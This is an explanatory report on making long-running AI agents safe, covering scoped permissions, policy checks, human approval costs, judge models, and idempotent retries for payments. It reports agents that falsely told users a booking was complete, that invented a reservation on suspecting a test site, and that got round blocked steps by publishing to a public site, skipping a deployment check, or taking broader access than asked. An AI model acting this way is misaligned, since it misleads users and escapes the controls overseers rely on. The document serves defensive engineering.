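A flight-booking run shows how a false belief can spread to other systems. The agent clicked "Pay" and didn't check the next page. It then claimed to see a message confirming the payment, but the browser still showed the payment form. The agent then created two calendar entries with a reservation number and told the user that the booking was complete. On a real trip, the traveler might not learn that the booking had failed until they got to the airport.

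In other runs, agents guessed the email addresses of new employees instead of looking them up. Six times, an agent wrote to an address at "angsana.com" instead of "angsanacapital.com". If the wrong address had belonged to somebody, a stranger would have received the message.

These results don't give a leak rate for any particular company. Even the same model on the same tasks could score quite differently in the two environments, and one model scored 58.3% in Singapore's version and 35.0% in Korea's. One AI model both played the user and graded the runs, and people rechecked only a tenth of them. In the flight-booking task, some agents remarked that they seemed to be on a test site, and one invented a reservation for that reason, so agents might be more careful on a real site.

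### Health care, finance and infrastructure

The same chain applies in higher-stakes settings, although its weak points are different. Rahman and colleagues cite a new benchmark that tests whether agents can run health-care workflows from start to finish, and warn that an agent could alter a patient's record beyond recovery. Even when the record can be restored, that may not be enough, because a nurse may already have given a wrong dose that the agent entered. Someone has to catch the error before anybody acts on it, and a plausible wrong dose is much harder to notice than a missing database.

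In finance, it's hard to keep an agent's permissions narrower than its task when the task is to move money. A bank can correct its own ledger with a second entry, but getting money back from an outside account usually depends on other people. Small errors can also add up. An agent that misreads a refund policy might overpay thousands of customers by $20 each, with every payment too small to require a manager's approval.

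In a power grid or a water system, the effects are physical and can arrive within seconds. Restoring the control software wouldn't undo the harm to a hospital that had lost power for an hour. The second link is therefore especially important here. Operators often keep control systems separate from office networks, so an office agent there would have no tool that could reach them. These comparisons are based on how the settings work rather than on measurements of agents in them, and the incidents and tests above mostly involve software, office work and media files.

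### Why incident counts give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of risky runs, and a collection of incidents provides at best the number of failures. Suppose a database lists 100 destructive deletions by agents in a year. If people reported every deletion and agents did ten million risky runs, the rate was one in 100,000. If agents did ten billion, it was one in 100 million. If people reported only one deletion in 50, both estimates would be 50 times too low. Under plausible assumptions, the same list could therefore fit rates that differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

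The list is also unreliable. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), whose AI-generated explanation mentions "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. Whether the Swedish television case counts as an agent incident depends on whom the person compiling the list believes. An increase in reports from one year to the next could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

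A company that sells agents can count the runs its customers start, but it usually learns about damage only if a customer complains or its own software flags the run. It also decides for itself what counts as an incident, and it has a reason to prefer a low count, while a company that sells protection against agents has a reason to prefer a high one. To calculate a useful rate, researchers would have to define a set of runs in which the agent could have done serious damage, then check all of them, or a random sample, to see whether it did.

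Incident reports are useful for finding out how damage happens. One well-documented case can show that a forgotten token can expose a live database, and any company can then check its own files for such tokens. But the cases that reach the press are mostly deletions, because people notice when a database disappears. An agent that wrongly changes a few hundred prices in the same database may do more harm over a year without anyone reporting it.

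## Limits on action that do not depend on the agent's judgment

A "do not delete" rule in the brief works only if the agent still has the rule in its context and applies it correctly. If the agent's database login lacks the right to delete, the database rejects delete commands even when the agent has lost the rule or thinks it is working on a test copy.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, recommends such limits over written rules, especially for riskier actions. It advises companies to use access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool, instead of a prompt that tells it not to. It adds that prompts tend to differ from one user to the next, while a limit built into the system can be the same for everyone.

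A limit has to prevent an effect, such as deleting files, whichever tool the agent uses. If the harness blocks the delete command but lets the agent run Python, the agent can delete the same files with a script. It's therefore safest to put the limit on the database or storage account itself. The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own permissions, because the limit would then depend on its judgment again.

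### Limits around the agent

The most direct limit is to give the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that archives old customer records needs to read two tables, add rows to a third and change one status column, and many databases can grant exactly those rights. The agent could still archive the wrong customers, but someone could change their status back. IMDA adds that an agent should never have more access than the person who assigned the task.

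Credentials should also expire. The PocketOS agent used a token left in an unrelated file. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, Fisher (2026) warns in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US standards agency NIST, that agents may find abandoned credentials and use them to extend their access. A token that expires when its job ends is useless to an agent that finds it a month later. Expiry doesn't restrict what an agent does while its credential is valid, so for a job that lasts days, the harness can request a new credential for each part, with only the rights that part needs.

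Keeping test and live systems separate protects the live system only if no credential within the agent's reach works on both. Agents do confuse the two, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test one. If the agent's login works only on the test system, this mistake can't damage live data.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but only if the delay is long enough. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 6 pm on Sunday, before most offices reopen. A seven-day delay would cover the weekend, but it would also cost more in storage and keep personal data longer, which matters if a customer has asked the company to erase it.

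Backups stored separately help when nobody notices an agent's mistake in time, but only if the agent's credentials can't reach them. Otherwise, one mistaken command can delete both the data and the backup. Even with nightly backups, up to a day of work can be lost.

Rate and spending caps limit the damage a mistake can do before someone reacts. The clean-up script from the previous section reportedly deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Capped at 100 deletions a minute, it would have deleted about 170 in that time and needed more than nine hours for the rest. Spending caps should cover daily totals as well as single payments, so they also stop a long series of small overpayments.

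### A deletion request, step by step

A policy check is software that examines each request after the model makes it and before a tool carries it out, so it can stop an action outside the task's scope. Unlike the limits above, it takes the agent's reason for acting into account, at least in part.

One of the incidents on which Anthropic bases its examples began when a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". (A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository.) The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. Suppose the pattern matched 14 branches. A check could handle the request like this:

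1. It identifies the target. It expands the pattern into 14 names and finds that all of them are on the shared server. If the agent had put the command inside a script, the check would have to read the script.
2. It compares the target with the authorized scope. The user named no branches and may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Six of the 14 belong to colleagues.
3. It classifies reversibility. Nine branches are already merged into the main version, so their content would survive. The other five may hold the only copy of somebody's work.
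4. It allows the action, refuses it or asks.

A simple policy for the last step could be:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly within scope | Allow | Allow if the user named this exact target, otherwise ask |
| Scope unclear | Allow and report, or ask | Ask |
| Outside scope | Refuse | Refuse |

Here the scope is unclear and five of the deletions are hard to undo, so the check should request approval. One request is enough if it lists all 14 branches and marks those five. After approval, the harness should delete the listed branches instead of running the pattern again, because a new branch may match it by then.

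During an overnight run, there may be nobody available to approve an action. IMDA recommends denying the action by default in that case. A denial needn't end the run, because the agent can skip that action and continue with other work.

The refusal should also include what the agent may do instead, since agents often respond to an obstacle by looking for another way to finish the job. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another example from the company, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

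### How well an automatic check works

Anthropic has published results for auto mode, the policy check in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent can read files and edit the project without the check, because reading changes nothing and edits are easy to review and undo. A separate model checks most other actions, including shell commands, unless a narrow rule set by the user allows them.

The model that checks the agent's actions sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. So if the agent wrongly explains that a storage volume is only for testing, the explanation can't affect the model's decision. But the model also can't verify whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. This check is a weaker safeguard than a login without delete rights, because it replaces the agent's judgment with another model's.

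The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic tested both on its employees' real tool calls:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |

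Adding the second stage lets more harmful actions through, but the check would be hard to use without it. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. At the rates in the table, an agent doing only harmless work would reach that limit after about 235 calls with the first stage alone and about 5,000 with both.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for honest mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history. A brief that names the exact object and actions would probably help here too, because it gives the check something definite to compare the agent's actions with.

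Even an imperfect check can greatly reduce the risk. The section on instructions described an agent with a 55% chance of taking at least one overeager action in 20 risky tasks. If a check stopped 83% of those actions, the chance that at least one got through would fall to about 13%, assuming the check worked as well on those tasks as on Anthropic's 52 cases.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares real sessions from May and June that the company's safety software had flagged for review. A model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and those who approve actions by hand may work on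 riskier systems. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

The company also describes actions the check has stopped in its own offices. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account.

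Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the check may have a small effect on token use, cost and delay, and in August the company stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens. All these results come from the company that sells the product, so an independent test on ordinary work would be valuable.

### When to ask a person

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing a loss L, and asking someone about it costs c. Letting the action proceed costs pL on average. If the person always catches a harmful action, asking costs only c. The system should therefore ask when

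pL > c.

A 0.1% chance of losing $1,000,000 is an expected loss of $1,000, far more than the $5 cost of an interruption. Asking would be worthwhile at any chance of harm above 1 in 200,000.

Real reviewers miss things. If a reviewer catches only a share q of harmful actions, asking costs c plus the expected loss from the ones that get through, (1 − q)pL. The rule becomes

qpL > c.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

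With q at 13.6%, asking about the million-dollar action still saves $136 on average. But if the possible loss is $10,000, asking saves only $1.36 on average and costs $5, so it isn't worthwhile. It would be worthwhile with a perfect reviewer, because asking would then save $10 on average.

Trivial questions also make important ones less effective. If q falls from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, the value of asking about the million-dollar action falls from $170 to $50. Each of those prompts would then cost an average of $2.40 in lost attention, in addition to the cost of the interruption.

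Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers approved. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have let 110 through. For the million-dollar action, the tester's click would add only $5.70 of protection, barely more than it costs. A reviewer who read the command properly could add as much as $110.

The study is decent evidence that a routine click on a permission prompt provides little protection, though people probably take more care with their own company's database than these testers did in a practice environment. The study also didn't measure how often auto mode blocked harmless commands.

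This weakens the argument, mentioned in the first section, that human review can make a moderately reliable agent acceptable. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes the same argument. It may hold when the reviewer reads and tests finished code, but it's much less likely to hold when they approve commands one at a time.

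The agent shouldn't estimate p and L itself. If it wrongly believes a volume is only for testing, it will estimate the loss as close to zero and see no reason to ask for approval. Developers rarely know p either, so in practice they have to sort actions into types and decide in advance which types need approval.

### How people approve in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands are probably harmless. The same users, however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step, since they may just prefer another approach.

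Many users avoid the permission prompts. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically. Many of those rules allow any Python script, which in practice allows almost anything.

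Users tend to switch to automatic approval as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarizes Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the new users had fewer than 50 sessions and the experienced users had 750 or more. Experienced users may have learned which work is safe, or they may just be tired of approving each action. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and both probably play a part.

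A better design is to request fewer approvals, each covering more of the work. @IT describes an approach from the NIST post in which a person approves a "flight plan" at the start, and the system stops the agent if it leaves the approved range. In the archiving job, the person would approve the tables, actions and maximum number of customers once, then hear from the agent only about exceptions.

IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and describes how Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands in plain language. Before a database backup, for example, the agent tells the user that the command creates a compressed copy and won't modify the original.

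IMDA also suggests tracking how often people reject requests and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate can mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent is good. To tell which, a company could add a few harmless test prompts that look dangerous, as Anthropic did, and count how many its reviewers catch.

### What official guidance recommends

Three sets of guidance from 2026 deal with permissions and approval. Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with partner agencies in May. Singapore issued the current version of its framework the same month. NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed Fisher's August post and set out ten principles in October, which Biometric Update summarizes in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

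| | Cyber agencies | NIST | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The minimum for the task, and agents can't change their own | Minimal and revocable | The minimum for the task, and no more than the authorizing person has |
| Credentials | Expire when the job is complete | Short-lived for short-lived agents | Limited by time or session |
| Enforcement | A central policy decides each request | Permissions stay separate from what the agent decides to try | Fixed access controls preferred to prompts |
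| Human approval | Before high-impact actions, with designers or operators deciding which ones need it | When the stakes rise, with a warning that people approve frequent requests by reflex | Before irreversible, high-stakes or unusual actions, with audits of the reviewers |

They largely agree on access and credentials but differ mainly in how much they trust human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate calls it an important control and recommends it before actions such as resetting systems and deleting critical records. For the highest-stakes actions, it wants several agents to agree as well as a person. NIST and Singapore also support approval, but pay more attention to how it fails when people get too many requests. The tester study supports their caution. The Digital Transformation Agency's separate rules for Australian government agencies also call for human intervention in irreversible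 or high-risk actions.

Companies can't yet follow all of this advice with standard products. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. IMDA notes that permission systems usually grant a fixed set of rights, while the rights an agent needs can change during a task. This is a particular problem in long runs, where an agent may need to change a table for ten minutes and only read it for the rest of the day. The cyber agencies recommend granting such rights for the sub-task and revoking them immediately afterwards.

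### Whether limits defeat the purpose

People use long-running agents so that they don't have to supervise every step. If an agent asks for approval at each of 500 steps and every answer takes a minute, someone spends more than eight hours answering. Isolating the agent avoids these requests, but someone has to configure each new capability, and a job that needs the internet breaks the isolation. Anthropic reports that at companies that adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes, although the more productive engineers may have been the ones who chose it.

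Tight limits can make a system less safe if people respond by turning them off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

The best reply is that limits can follow reversibility, so that an agent works freely where mistakes are cheap to undo. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, did this with its own IT requests. It scored each type by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic:

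| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. |
| 30% | Failed connections, accounting updates | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix. An engineer approves it. |
| 10% | Changes to live systems, security or permissions | Nothing |

Most requests no longer need an engineer, so the agent is still useful despite the limits. But the case study gives no error rates, and Dayos's classification of access requests as fully reversible is questionable. If the agent gives someone access to a confidential folder by mistake, an administrator can revoke the access, but the person may already have read the files. It's better to classify an action by whether someone can undo its consequences, which may be harder than reversing the action itself.

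A company can also move work into the freer group by making more actions reversible. Suppose a deletion has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake. If the data can't be restored and is worth $1,000,000, the expected loss is $1,000 and the agent should ask. If deletion takes effect after seven days and cancelling it costs $50 of someone's time, the expected loss is five cents, provided someone notices the mistake within the week. That is less than the $5 it costs to ask, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

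This doesn't work for jobs whose purpose is to do something irreversible, such as paying suppliers. An agent can prepare 200 payments overnight and have a person release them in the morning, which saves most of the labor. But if the payments have to go out at 3 am, the company must either wake someone up to release them or let the agent do it and accept the risk up to a spending cap.

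## Catching mistakes during a run and undoing them

A company that lets an agent release payments at 3 am needs a way to catch a wrong one while its staff are asleep. The agent itself isn't well suited to this. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own first mistake in only about one run in seven. They usually noticed it only after the environment returned an error message. A harness can provide more signals like this by checking the agent's work during the run.

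### Ways to detect a mistake

Tests are the easiest check to run when the brief contains something a program can measure. The archiving brief from the section on instructions requires the customer table to keep the same number of rows. The harness can count the rows after every 500 customers and stop the run if the number has changed, so a mistake affects at most one batch.

Checking the actual state of the environment catches an agent's false beliefs about it. In the website run, the agent wrongly assumed it had moved into the repository. Printing the current folder's name before writing the first page would have exposed the error about 20 steps earlier. The best time to check is just before an action that depends on the belief, because the result of an earlier check may be out of date.

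The harness can also require a source for each stored fact. If an agent tries to save "refund approved" in its notes, it must cite the tool result that shows the approval, or the harness rejects the note. This works well against made-up facts, but less well against misread ones, which have a real source.

A stall rule ends a run that has stopped making progress, for example after ten steps with no new information and no change to the work. It would have cut short the 81 turns of waiting in the renamed-account run. A cap on the number of steps would also stop long runs that are going well.

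Finally, a second model can act as a judge, reading the record and looking for errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimated how often each of these controls would have both seen and reached the error in their 95 failed runs. They also chose the most direct control for each run:

| Control | Runs in which it would have reached the error | Runs in which it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 70 (74%) | 11 |
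| Task brief and scope fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Re-checking the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Stall and stopping rules | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| A source for each stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |

These figures are Claude's judgments about records, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. A judge that "would have reached" an error had the evidence but could still have missed the error, as the agents usually did. Tests probably score low because in most of the runs the agents were answering benchmark questions, which rarely come with anything to test. Tests would almost certainly do better in coding work.

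### Whether a second model can find the mistake

Rahman and colleagues gave six frontier models the full records of 1,423 runs and asked each model to find the first mistake, if there was one. On coding tasks, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the exact step in 26.8% of the runs that contained a mistake. On Terminal-Bench, the best was GPT-5.5, at 32.3%. The models did better on the much shorter science runs, where GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%.

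The models often came close to finding the first mistake. GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 22% of the coding runs and came within three steps in 49%. That would be close enough for an engineer looking for a bug in a log, but if a harness restores a run to a point three steps after the mistake, the mistake is still in the run.

Judges score much higher at telling whether a run contains any mistake at all, but a judge can score well by flagging every run. Rahman and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of faulty runs that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The best score on Terminal-Bench was 88%, but flagging every run would have scored 86%, because three quarters of the runs contained a mistake. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 80% of the Terminal-Bench runs that had no marked mistake, and 55% of the coding runs that had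 none. Claude Opus 4.6 raised far fewer false alarms on the coding runs, about 17%, but caught only 32% of the faulty ones.

False alarms matter even more when a judge checks a run after every step. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 45% of faultless 30-step runs.

Newer models may be better judges, and training helps too. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters, on 1,904 runs in which people had marked each step as correct or incorrect. Scout first learned from written explanations that matched those labels, then practised on its own, with rewards for matching the labels.

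The reward had to discourage Scout from calling every step correct, which is right most of the time. For faulty runs, the main part of the reward was therefore

R = (share of correct steps recognized) × (share of wrong steps caught).

Suppose a 30-step run has three wrong steps, and a checker's score is the share of correct steps it recognizes multiplied by the share of wrong steps it catches. A checker that calls every step correct scores 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 0.5. A checker that recognizes 24 of the 27 correct steps and two of the three wrong ones scores 0.59. Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located the first mistake in a run more accurately than much larger models did, including in science runs, a field it hadn't trained on.

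### Choosing among finished runs

Scout can also choose the best of several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five recorded attempts per task, keeping the one that Scout rated highest raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% when it chose from the same attempts. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini amounts to about five tasks. The gains were smaller elsewhere, with success rising from 75.6% to 78.0% on coding tasks and from 50.1% to 53.2% on science tasks.

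This method works only if the effects of the rejected runs can be discarded. If five agents each fix the same bug in their own copy of a program, the developer can keep one copy and delete the other four. But if five agents each pay a supplier, choosing the best run still leaves four unwanted payments. The benchmark avoids this problem because every attempt runs in a separate sandbox.

A company can still use the method for part of such a job. Several agents can each prepare a list of payments without access to the bank, a judge or a person can choose one list, and the harness can make the payments on it once. However, the agents need a realistic copy of the data, and five attempts cost about five times as much as one.

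### Predicting failure before a run ends

Stopping a run that will fail early on would save time and might prevent damage. Several published systems reportedly predict failure well from the first part of a run, with AUROC values of 0.85 to 0.94. AUROC, like the discrimination score for an agent's confidence, measures how well a predictor ranks failures against successes. Random guessing scores 0.5.

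*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of that apparent skill comes from recognizing hard tasks. In the paper's example, an agent solves one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A predictor that uses only these two rates, with no data from the individual runs, scores 0.90 across the 20 attempts. But it gives all ten attempts at the same task the same risk, so it can't help decide which of them to stop.

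Early predictors, including published systems and probes that read the model's internal activity, scored between 0.50 and 0.55 when the comparison was limited to attempts by the same model at the same task. In one collection of runs, the score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Failures therefore become easier to predict later in a run, but by then a mistake may already have caused damage.

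Researchers replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to find out how good a predictor would have to be. The predictor needed a score of about 0.84 with a large budget, or 0.93 with a smaller one, before stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks. Using the budget on tasks that looked easier worked much better. In one replay, the agent solved 162 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn.

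The required scores are for saving tokens. If the goal is to prevent harm, such as a failed run destroying a database, a weaker predictor might be worth using to call a person. But at 0.50 to 0.55, the alarms would be nearly random. Better agents may not make prediction easier. Among 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict in the stronger ones, and the score for the two strongest was no better than guessing.

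A company is therefore better off checking for particular errors, such as a changed row count, than relying on a general forecast of failure.

### Why going back is often not enough

After a mistake is detected, the agent can be restored to a checkpoint, a state saved before the mistake, and try again. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so the agent would have run into it again. In the other four, the error had spread beyond the agent's own state, so restoring that state would not have fully undone it.

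Restoring a checkpoint gives the agent another attempt with the same information. This can fix a random mistake, because the agent may choose differently the second time, but it won't help if the brief names the wrong database. The harness also has to select the right checkpoint, which is difficult because even the best judges usually fail to identify the exact step where the run went wrong.

Even 35 is probably too high for agents that act on real systems, because these runs took place in sandboxes and left almost nothing outside the agent to undo.

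Making a new plan without going back has a similar weakness, because the plan may rest on the same false belief. If the agent in the renamed-account run had noticed that it was waiting too long and sent a reminder, the reminder would have gone to the same wrong colleague, because the agent still believed it had asked Alex Turner. To recover, it would have had to delete that belief, look up who received the message, and plan again. It would also have had to change the account's name back, because a checkpoint of the agent's own state doesn't include the chat server.

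Recording where each note came from helps with undoing mistakes as well as detecting them, because the harness can find the notes that depend on a false one and remove them along with it. Without these records, the agent may correct "Alex has the question" but keep "waiting for Alex" as its current task.

### Retries and idempotency keys

Some failures leave an agent unsure whether its action happened. Suppose it asks a bank to pay a supplier $500 and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, the bank may have paid but its reply was lost, or the bank may still be processing the payment. The agent can't tell these cases apart. If it sends the request again, the supplier gets $1,000 in the last two cases.

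Software engineers usually solve this with an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The bank stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and doesn't pay again. The sender can then repeat the request until it gets a reply.

Without a key, the agent can look for the payment before trying again, but this doesn't always work. Suppose it checks after two minutes, finds nothing and pays again. If the bank was still processing the first request and completes it later, the supplier gets both payments. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking avoids this if the delay has no known limit. To ensure the supplier is paid even if the first request is lost, the agent has to send another at some point, and the first could always arrive after that. If the bank guarantees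 a maximum processing time, the agent can wait that long, plus any delay before new payments show up in the bank's list, and then check.

### How a restored agent pays twice

Keys protect against double payments only if the repeated request carries the old key, and a restored agent may not send it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how this happens:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint before the payment.
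2. The agent writes a request to send Bob $500 and makes up a unique reference for it. The bank pays.
3. The agent crashes while handling a later message, and the harness restores the checkpoint.
4. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it writes the request again, with a new reference.
5. The bank finds no earlier payment with that reference and sends another $500.

An ordinary program usually repeats its request exactly, but a language model writes a new one. Deriving the key from the text of the request doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent writes "Invoice 2041" the first time and "Payment for invoice 2041" the second, the two keys differ.

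Zheng and colleagues tested this in a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Ten runs in one setup can't show how common the problem is, but users have reported repeated tool calls or similar faults in all 12 agent frameworks the researchers surveyed.

Durable execution is a more careful way to resume a program. The system logs the result of every completed step. After a crash, it runs the program again from the start but returns the stored result for each step already in the log. This assumes that the program makes the same requests in the same order, which a language model may not do. The log therefore has to include the model's output, so that the harness reuses the original request instead of generating a new one. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a recovery system called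 Crab that gives a restored agent stored responses so that it doesn't repeat completed actions.

Zheng and colleagues propose a different fix for cases where the agent does write a new request. A second model would compare the new request with those in the log of irreversible actions. If it had the same purpose as a logged request, the harness would return the old result. If the recipient had changed, the harness would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of the run. They haven't built this system yet, and the second model could get the comparison wrong.

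### A safe sequence for an action that can't be repeated

The harness can avoid most of these problems by handling each payment in a fixed order:

1. **Record the intent.** It saves the exact request, such as "pay supplier 17 $500 for invoice 2041", along with a key that it creates itself.
2. **Check.** It compares the supplier and amount with the invoice, and looks for an earlier payment of the same invoice.
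3. **Act with the fixed key.** It sends the saved request without asking the model to write it again.
4. **Read back.** It finds the payment in the bank's records and compares the amount and recipient with the intent.
5. **Record the result.** It marks the invoice as paid and stores the bank's reference.

The record has to be outside the state that a checkpoint restores. Otherwise, going back would erase the intent and its key together with the agent's memory of the payment. With the record intact, the harness can resume from any point:

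| Where the run breaks off | What may have happened | What the harness does next |
|---|---|---|
| After recording the intent | Nobody has paid | Checks, then sends the saved request |
| After sending, before a reply | The bank has paid, is still paying or never got the request | Sends the saved request again with the same key |
| After the reply, before recording it | The bank has paid | Reads the payment back and records it |

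The key should identify what the payment is for, for example by including the invoice number. If the harness builds the key only from the supplier and amount, two genuine $500 invoices from the same supplier get the same key, and the bank pays only one. A key also doesn't protect against paying the wrong supplier, so the check in the second step is still needed.

Some services don't accept keys, and others may delete old ones before a long job resumes. The harness then has to wait and check whether the payment appears. If it still doesn't appear and the service doesn't guarantee a processing time, the harness should list the payment as uncertain and leave the decision to a person.

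### How often agents repeat an action

Li measured duplicate actions in 25,930 short runs with nine recent models. The agents worked with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and a program injected faults into their requests. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect. Most runs included the instruction to do everything exactly once. The results depended heavily on the type of fault:

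| Fault | Duplicates, six stronger models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Action completed, reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Action completed, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| Request still in progress when the agent gave up waiting | 56% | about 70% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. This is enough when it already has, but it doesn't help when the request is still in progress. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets no error to investigate. These percentages apply only to runs with the fault in question, so they don't show how often such faults occur in ordinary work.

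The services mattered more than the models for the two hardest faults. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys unprompted in 98% of the runs with faults. In runs where a request was delayed, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key did. It's therefore safer to have the harness attach the key than the agent.

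Waiting was a much slower substitute. In one test, delayed requests took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours to complete:

| Method | Runs with every action done exactly once | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every action, attached by the harness | 94% | 1.5 min |

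A harness can also make mistakes more likely by automatically repeating failed requests. Many software libraries do this without reporting it to the program that called them. When Li added such retries, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated the action before the model could check whether it had already gone through. Developers should switch off automatic retries for any action that changes something and has no key.

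Being able to check an action can also give false reassurance. Among actions with no key, the stronger models duplicated about 30% of those they could look up, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't look an action up, they usually asked a person.

Wording mattered too. Removing the sentence about acting exactly once raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could resolve. The sentence takes almost no effort to add, so it belongs in any brief that involves payments or messages.

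### Recovery at different stages of an action

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested recovery on multi-step business tasks. Each agent did the same task twice, once normally and once with a fault, to distinguish failures to recover from an inability to do the task at all. In the main experiment, which used two small Llama models and lost replies as the fault, agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the faulty versions of those completed runs, they succeeded without duplicates only 46.7% of the time.

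Newer models didn't do better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in about 21% of cases when the system simply retried failed calls, although they completed around 80% of normal runs.

This seems to contradict Li's finding that strong models almost never duplicate an action after a lost reply. The results probably differ because UndoBench mainly measured the retry methods, which repeated calls after an error, whereas Li let the models decide what to do. The 46.7% could also be far higher or lower with a different mix of services, since only three of the 12 tasks used services that recognized keys, and on five others, simple retries caused a duplicate every time.

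The comparison between stages of an action is more informative. Sah and colleagues interrupted four of the tasks before, during and after the change, using the two newer models:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during it | Fault after it, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key, where the service accepts one | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

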